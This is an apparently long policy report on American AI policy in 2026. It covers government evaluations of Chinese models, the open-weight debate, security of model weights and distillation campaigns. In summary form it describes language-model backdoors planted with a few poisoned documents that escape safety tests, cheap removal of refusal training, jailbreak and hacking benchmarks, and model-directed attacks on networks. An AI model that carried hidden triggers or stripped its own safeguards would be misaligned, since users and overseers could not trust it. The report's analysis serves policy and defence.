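CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025 and in hacking ability to one from February 2026. That gives a hospital or a water company four months' warning of new hacking abilities, which isn't long to repair old software.

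Outside estimates mostly agree that Chinese models trail American ones but vary on the size of the gap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese digest of its report. In November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reported that new tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also found Chinese open-weight models behind their American rivals. In April 2025, an unnamed American AI executive put the lead at about three months in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025).

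CNAS (2026) argued that officials should worry less about how far Chinese models lag and more about what they can do in absolute terms. The results for Kimi K3 support this. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% at building attacks on known browser flaws. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

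The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network could be much harder to attack.

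Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compared K3's score with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the testers did not name. That average is hard to reconcile with the GLM-5.2 report from the same month, where the highest American score on the browser test was 57%. The testers may have used newer models or a different set-up. GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two reports, from 21% to 24%.

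### What "four times as many" means

In its censorship tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. To measure this, CAISI asks politically sensitive questions and calculates the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates behind the fourfold figure. DeepSeek's models agreed with 12% of the talking points in Chinese and 5% in English, while the American models agreed with 2% to 3%. That figure fits the Chinese results, since 12% is four times 3%. In English the ratio is about two, a difference of only two or three percentage points.

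A school that uses DeepSeek to teach Chinese history might notice this, but a company that uses it to answer English emails about late deliveries probably never would. The ratio doesn't mean that DeepSeek's models repeat propaganda in most of their answers, even to sensitive questions in Chinese. The American models didn't score zero, so the measure must reflect something besides party control, perhaps claims common in the text that all these models learn from.

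CAISI found a similar difference between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek, so the two models' figures aren't comparable. Testing either model only in English would have missed most of the problem.

### Were the comparisons fair?

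The claim about cost depends heavily on one American model, GPT-5 mini, which was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI's choice of a small model was sensible because it performed about as well as DeepSeek's best. But seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the newer GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

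Huxiu reports a much bigger difference in China's favour, with Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Both findings can be true because CAISI measured the cost of completing a task, while market prices are usually per token, the small piece of text that models read and write. A model with cheap tokens can still cost more per task if it needs many more of them.

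CAISI tested the DeepSeek and Z.ai models by running their downloadable weights on its own servers, rather than using the companies' online services. These tests can't show what the companies do with customers' data. The House Select Committee on the CCP had reported that DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but an American business that runs the weights itself doesn't face that risk. CAISI warned that results from the companies' own services could differ, especially on security and safeguards.

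K3 was an exception, because the testers published their findings four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The testers said the hosting arrangements had limited them to a narrow range of tests.

Safeguards are the hardest part to compare because, in the GLM-5.2 report's safeguard tests, only the American models had filters as well as trained refusals. The comparison is realistic for a business that downloads a Chinese model and adds no filters, but it is less useful for judging which company trained its model more carefully.

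CAISI took some steps to test the Chinese models' capabilities fairly. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it had set up their models properly.

When CAISI later read the records of its hacking tests, it found three runs in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online and none in which DeepSeek's models had. There were at least 40 runs, so those three could have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score. GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 30 points on that benchmark.

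### Weak safeguards or sabotage?

There is good evidence that the models' safeguards are weak, though the later results are more mixed than the first ones. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted tailored attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the test. It also refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

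Chinese developers publish little that would help outsiders judge their safeguards. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

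The most worrying public finding on possible deliberate sabotage comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that DeepSeek writes more vulnerable code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Lohn (2026) cited the report in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Someone could have arranged this behavior on purpose. It could also be an accident, if training the model to follow the party line on these groups made it treat them as enemies in unrelated work.

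No one had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to a Rest of World report covered in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are very hard to find. Lohn noted research in which as few as 250 documents planted a trigger in a model. War on the Rocks explained that a compromised model can pass leading safety tests because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never type it.

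War on the Rocks also cited a 2025 search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that found about 352,000 suspicious files. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers models from all over the world and a suspicious file isn't the same as a trigger hidden in a model's weights.

CAISI's benchmarks are poorly suited to finding triggers because they measure how models respond to ordinary tasks and known attacks. In a joint report on Chinese models in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. Chinese officials have reason to worry about American models too, and Lohn thought they were well aware that a developer might be able to trigger hidden behaviour in its own system.

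### Intelligence on foreign projects

Little of the government's work on the fourth request is public. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List that year, which would restrict what American companies may sell to it. The Commerce Department still hadn't published the listing when Reuters reported the approval in June 2026. The delay suggests that the government found it easier to gather intelligence than to act on it while negotiating with Beijing.

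CAISI's public reports contain almost nothing of this kind. Its report on GLM-5.2 covers Z.ai's founding, revenue and stock market value, but not any military links. The House report has one annex on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu, and another that is classified. CNAS has proposed classified work on Chinese models at the Energy Department, which already has the laboratories and security clearances for it.

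### Security work or trade promotion?

The Commerce Department promotes American exports, and Secretary Lutnick presented the first evaluation partly as an advertisement. "American AI dominates", he said, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". Some of the measurements, especially the one on cost, seem more useful for selling American models than for assessing security. A Chinese journal that translated the CNAS report, quoted by Huxiu, dismissed the report's talk of security threats as lobbying for action to hold China back.

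But some of CAISI's results favored Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. Britain's institute, which has no obvious reason to promote American products, shared the work on K3. The tests themselves look like security work, even if the department used the first set to promote American AI.

Supporters of testing disagree about what should follow from it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) treats Chinese models as a security problem that requires a government response short of a general ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes giving American and Chinese models the same safety tests and making access to the American market depend on the results. This proposal would answer the charge of trade promotion better than any improvement in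 CAISI's methods, but it would also go far beyond what the plan asked of American developers.

The June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports made the charge harder to rebut. The two July evaluations came out anyway, so for a few weeks the public could read new reports on Chinese models but none devoted to American ones. Even if every report is accurate, publishing only those on foreign competitors gives buyers a distorted picture.

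The evaluations of Chinese models then seem to have stopped as well. In late November, the newest item on the office's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the evaluation of GLM-5.2. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, had asked the Commerce Department in an August letter why it had blocked CAISI's reports and how it would prevent cyber incidents involving future Chinese models.

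CNAS wants the department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI was slower than that even before the halt took full effect. It took 36 days to report on Kimi K2 Thinking and at least a month to report on GLM-5.2. It reported on K3 in a week, with Britain's help and by testing only the model's hacking ability.

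## Do American open-weight models serve the national interest?

The White House hoped that the world would build on American open-weight models. But in late July 2025, around when the plan came out, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads, and their lead has grown since. More American releases would help start-ups, researchers and businesses that handle private data. It is less clear that they would bring the country much influence. And if a release gave everyone a dangerous new ability, nobody could undo it.

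### What the White House wanted

The plan's first arguments for open models are practical. A start-up can adapt an open model without depending on a company that sells access to a closed one. A business or government agency that can't send its data to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers. Researchers often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments.

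That last argument applies to fewer models than the plan implies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training code and data private. Researchers can study such a model's behavior and internal workings, but they can't check what it learned from.

The White House also saw "geostrategic value" in open models, because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". But it left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and offered only to create a supportive environment for open models.

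The Biden administration had been more cautious, though not hostile. Its reporting rule for very large training runs covered both open and closed models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence of risks, judge it against set thresholds and be ready to act. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, considered NTIA's report far more positive than Biden's executive order but less able to set the agenda. The open-weight section of the 2025 plan does not call for monitoring, and it gives NTIA the job of promoting these models to small businesses.

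### The five actions

None of the plan's five actions on open models pays a developer to release one. The most unusual action is to develop a financial market for computing power. Large cloud companies often want long contracts that academics and many start-ups can't afford. On a spot market, a company with idle chips could sell a few days' use at the current price. On a forward market, a start-up could fix the price of chips it will need in six months. Such trading needs an agreed reference price, and a private firm had begun publishing an index of chip rental prices before the plan appeared. It is hard to establish what federal agencies have contributed to this market.

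Two of the plan's actions concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme through which the National Science Foundation gives researchers access to computers, models and data. The White House wanted technology companies to contribute more to the programme and a small permanent organisation to run it. In September 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations centre. In August, it and Nvidia had committed $152 million to a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open scientific models. This is probably the most direct federal support for American open models since the plan.

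The government announced larger sums for research in 2026, but they cover much besides open models. In July it pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science, although overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. In October the White House announced more than $6 billion for projects including computing credits and nuclear reactors for space, according to Kommersant's *Белый дом инвестирует $6 млрд в научные проекты* (2026).

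The White House science office was also supposed to publish a new strategy for federal AI research. According to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), the office still owed an AI plan in August 2026, possibly this one.

The results of the final action, NTIA's work with small and medium-sized businesses, are also hard to trace. Price may have influenced companies' choice of models more than any meeting could. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese open models because they were cheaper.

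### What American developers released

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, less than two weeks after the plan. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and the smaller of its two versions can run on a good laptop. The plan did not prompt the project, which OpenAI had announced in March.

Meta, by contrast, moved away from open weights. Llama had been the most popular American family of open models, and Meta had told the White House that open models were the best way to compete with China. A week after the plan appeared, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, the company did not release the weights of its new flagship, Muse Spark. It later returned to open weights on a smaller scale with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on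 Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

Nvidia filled part of the gap in June 2026 by releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

These choices fit the companies' business models. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both can profit when customers run a free model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. If they published the weights of their best models, any cloud company could offer those models for little more than the cost of running them.

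This may explain why American releases have been irregular. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because they can't plan around one-off American releases. It adds that the leading American companies keep even their older models closed, in part because they fear distillation, the use of a model's outputs to train a rival. It proposes giving the companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

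### Who uses American open models

The best public figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models. It counted downloads from Hugging Face and the adapted versions that other people had built and posted there, and also used data from the OpenRouter marketplace. The last row of the table gives scores on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, as Tom's Hardware reported them.

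| Measure | Date | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads since November 2023 | March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Growth in that total over one year | March 2026 | 11.9 times | 4.1 times |
| Most downloaded family | March 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen, 942 million | Meta's Llama, 476 million |
| Share of new adapted versions | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Share of open-model use on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | At most 27% |
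| Ability score of a leading large model | Mid-2026 | Kimi K2.6, 53.9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 47.7 |

The trend is clear, but the download figures exaggerate how broad the Chinese lead is. Qwen accounts for about four-fifths of Chinese downloads. The other Chinese developers together have roughly 210 million, far fewer than the Americans. Much of Qwen's total comes from very small models, and automated software tests can download the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and use it for millions of customers. The OpenRouter figures avoid these problems, but they cover only one marketplace and the ten most used open models each month.

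Lambert and Brand also compared individual models with others of similar size. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while some well-known Chinese models had far fewer than expected. These results support the Manhattan Institute's view that American developers lose users mainly because they release too little. But part of the early demand for gpt-oss may have come from curiosity about OpenAI's first open model in six years.

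The best Chinese open models passed the best American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and they still led in January 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra's score suggests that Nvidia hadn't closed the gap by the summer.

### How much influence does a free model bring?

In July 2026, after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the fullest recent statement of the case. The signatories argued that the United States will lead in AI only if the technology spreads to factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses. They wrote that open models would lower prices and spare customers from depending on one supplier. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not, according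 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

These are good arguments for having open models, but most of them would apply to a good model from any country. An American factory that runs the Chinese model Qwen on its own machines gets the low price and keeps its data in-house. To argue that the model should be American, supporters need to show that the country gains something when others use it.

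American open-weight models plausibly serve the national interest in some ways. Engineers who learn one family of models and write software around it are likely to use its next version. A model's training also affects what it will say about politics, though CAISI's tests of DeepSeek found only a small difference in English. And a country that relies on foreign models may not get the next one, though Meta's turn to closed models shows that American suppliers can also withhold new models.

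But an open-weight model gives its country of origin little power over the people who use it. The developer can't switch it off, raise its price or choose its users, while a US company that sells access to a closed model can at least cut off a customer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta's licence prohibited this, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

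### Does openness make models safer?

The Nvidia letter compared open models to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which thousands of people can check for faults. It argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

The comparison only partly holds, because a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still test an open model as much as they like and experiment on its internal workings. Some of the research at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on this access.

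A bigger problem is that flaws in open models are harder to repair. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. When the developer of an open model publishes a better version, the old copies remain in use. The developer also can't watch for misuse, ban a user or add a filter that everyone must use.

The remaining protection is mostly the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which is cheap to remove. In 2023 a team led by Simon Lermen removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. The retrained model refused about 1% of harmful requests in their tests.

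People now do this routinely. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such modified models on Hugging Face and found that 57% came from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones, so a ban on Chinese models would leave more than half of the uncensored versions untouched. Taking down an original upload does little because other users repackage and repost the models. The count doesn't show how many uncensored models are dangerous. Many are too weak to help much with a serious attack, and plenty of people want one for fiction or to avoid needless refusals.

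Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defences such as a vaccination campaign take years. He wrote that Anthropic did not want a ban on open weights and thought rigorous tests before release should settle such questions. He also opposed banning American use of Chinese models, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

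Both camps have money at stake. Closed developers would gain from rules that slow free competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported David Sacks's warning that safety rules for open models could become a form of regulatory capture. Nvidia gains when more companies buy chips to run open models themselves.

### How much risk does one more release add?

The strongest argument for releasing an American open-weight model is that equally capable models are already available. Someone planning a cyberattack can download GLM-5.2 today, so an American model of the same ability adds almost no danger. Regulators call this added danger marginal risk, and NTIA used the same measure in 2024.

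Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a determined attacker. Its researchers gave the model extra training to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker in both fields than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it may have been slightly better than existing open models. This test is much more useful than asking the model dangerous questions with its refusals in place. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and a result from August 2025 can't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026.

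AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in hacking. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from work for a non-specialist to problems for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well as closed models four months older. On simulated company networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025.

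The models' safeguards did little to stop AISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but agreed after a few more tries. The attacks also cost little. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4 Pro, which didn't get as far. As in the Kimi K3 test, the simulated networks had no defenders. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

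Both leading open models in this test were Chinese, so American companies could release considerably better open models than they have so far while adding little to the hacking risk. Those models would also be good enough to compete for users. Deciding whether to release a model is harder when it is well ahead of every open rival in a dangerous field. Such a model would attract the most users and carry the most risk. It would also set a new baseline, so the next developer could say that its own release added no risk.

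### Washington's shift in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the administration considered a much tougher policy on Chinese open models. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with their developers, according to a New York Times report covered in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After technology companies protested, officials turned to making American models more competitive. An industry alliance for open security tools, which Kelley (2026) described in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*, later grew to more than 230 members.

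Officials decided to target theft rather than openness. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model on a large scale, but defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept sanctions "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

In early August the White House showed technology companies its framework for covered frontier models, which are those the government judges to have passed a classified threshold of hacking ability. Companies may submit closed American models for testing before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models and explicitly says it doesn't restrict them after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration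 seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

From a safety point of view, the exemption is backwards, because a test before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The exemption probably does little harm while American open models remain behind the best closed ones, but it would matter a great deal if a company published a model near the threshold. The government may still be able to review some open models, since the Chinese news agency Xinhua cited people familiar with the framework who said that open models could face review after a leap in ability. In October the framework's text was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

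Federal support for open models has been less consistent than the exemption suggests. Stan noted that the White House listed twelve branches of AI in its August 2026 strategy on technology and national security without mentioning open weights. The omission proves little, because the White House also said the list was not comprehensive. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

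### What would change minds

A good trial could lead supporters of open release to reconsider. Researchers would remove the safeguards from a leading open model and give it to one group of novices, while another group used only a search engine and textbooks. If the first group did much better on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, it would be hard to argue that release adds no risk. A major attack would have a similar effect if it depended on an open model and the developer of a closed model would probably have detected it.

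People who worry about releasing model weights should be more willing to accept it if safeguards could survive tampering, and some early evidence suggests they can. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with about 7 billion weights. The models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, and their other abilities hardly declined. However, they could use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Nobody knows how well the method would work on a model a hundred times larger. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to write and repair software.

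The claim about national influence is easier to test. If Nvidia, Amazon and others keep releasing strong models regularly, the American share of new adapted versions should rise well above its February 2026 level of 26%. If it doesn't, the shortage of American releases was not the main problem. A large rise would show only that people like the models. Supporters of the plan would also need to show that foreign companies and governments that adopt them go on to buy more American chips and services, or follow American technical standards more often, than those that choose Qwen.

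## Can developers protect their models from theft with voluntary help?

A developer that keeps its best model closed can no longer control who uses it once someone copies the weights. The White House proposed that federal agencies help leading developers prevent this, but did not set a level of security for them to reach. By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could probably keep out most criminals, but not a determined foreign government. Chinese companies had also found a way to copy some of the abilities of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without breaking in.

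### What the plan offered

The plan recommends one action to protect AI companies' secrets. The Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies are to work with leading developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations from security risks". The White House named hackers and insiders among those risks but did not describe what help the agencies would give. Christopher Covino of IAPS suggested it could include a federal programme for sharing threat information, expert teams that test a company's defences by attacking them, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence.

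Four other items in the plan bear on theft, although each has a wider or different purpose:

- The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST are to write standards for high-security data centres, with industry's help. These centres would run AI on secret government data and must withstand the most capable foreign states. A developer may contribute to the standards, but the plan doesn't ask it to meet them in its own data centres.
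- Homeland Security is to set up a centre where companies and agencies exchange information on threats to AI systems. A developer would report attacks and receive warnings.
- Homeland Security is also to advise companies on fixing weaknesses specific to AI, and agencies are to pass on the weaknesses they know about. Developers would mainly receive this advice. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, had already published a guidebook on voluntary sharing in January 2025, as Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, reported.
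- NIST is to work with AI and security companies so that incident response teams have standards and equipment for AI failures, and CISA is to add AI to its response playbooks. Developers would contribute expertise.

The information centre was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Nick Andersen of CISA told an industry audience that the government wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some in the industry doubted that a new body was needed. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the sharing centres that industries such as finance and health care already run.

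The White House moved faster on software flaws, launching GOLD EAGLE in July 2026. Created under that summer's cybersecurity order, it is a clearinghouse in which companies volunteer to help find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Treasury manages it, according to CyberScoop (2026). K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes a programme that uses frontier models to find flaws, which is different from protecting the models from theft.

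Legal risk may also discourage companies from sharing information. Homeland Security has revived a council where infrastructure companies discuss threats with the government, but the new version lacks its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Rival AI developers have similar reasons to worry about antitrust law when they share information about suspicious customers.

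### How hard it is to protect a model

In 2024, RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, published the most widely used scale of security for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | RAND's rough picture of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
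| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said neither fully met even that level (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

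The objection to the exact rating is fair, but Anthropic's own statements support the general conclusion. In May 2025, Anthropic described its new security standard as protection against thieves who don't work for a state, and that month it also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop such insiders or state hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws.

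Anthropic also listed ten controls in that report, including two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If a model fills one terabyte and unusual traffic can't exceed one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy it, which gives the company time to notice. But outsiders can't judge the controls properly, because Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

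Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's network does little to protect small secrets. According to Mehta, US officials recently revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some encryption standards. The method behind such software may fit in a few pages, so a thief could email it out or copy it into a notebook.

Anthropic expects protecting models from theft to get harder. Developers keep adding data centres run by companies with uneven security, and better models help attackers. Also, if developers stop a state from copying a model by posing as a customer, it may have more reason to steal the weights.

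RAND concluded in 2024 that companies could not yet reach the highest level of protection without help from the national security agencies. This supports the plan's basic idea, since a company can't buy classified intelligence on who is trying to steal its models. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a centre whose work includes protecting AI systems from theft. But Cybersecurity Dive warned when the plan came out that layoffs at CISA and departures from NIST could leave those agencies struggling to do the work the plan gave them.

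### Known intrusions and insiders

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, according to CryptoSlate's summary of a New York Times report.

In 2026 attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices by planting malicious code in software packages that many programmers use. They reached some of the company's source code and stole a few credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they took core intellectual property, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

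Then in July, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, as *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reported. They took over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) noted that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes are a good sign, because the company learns of a weakness from someone who wants it fixed. Still, RAND's scale would put three people from a small firm far below a state agency.

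Insiders can steal from a developer without breaking into its systems. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

Anthropic had a less serious case that April. A few contractors at firms that label its training data exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public and the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this only from an outside tip, then cut off access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

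No one is reported to have taken a frontier model's weights in any of these cases, but a theft could have gone unreported. A competent spy tries to leave no trace, and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### Copying through the front door

A company can distill a stronger model without breaking in, by collecting the model's answers as a customer and training its own model on them. This gives the company only some of the stronger model's abilities, whereas stealing the weights would give it the whole model.

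The fullest federal account is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

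The companies got around American developers' geographic restrictions through cloud services, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' systems switched automatically to another. The agencies also reported that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

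Distillation almost certainly happened on a large scale, but the agencies' claim that it was the "core" of these companies' strategy is harder to accept on the published evidence. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions a large model learns from in its first stage of training. They could matter much more in later stages, when developers use smaller sets of good examples to teach skills such as reasoning and programming.

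The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and share information with other developers and cloud companies. All of these steps are voluntary. Altering answers can also harm honest customers, because a developer that wrongly suspects one will give that customer worse answers without saying so.

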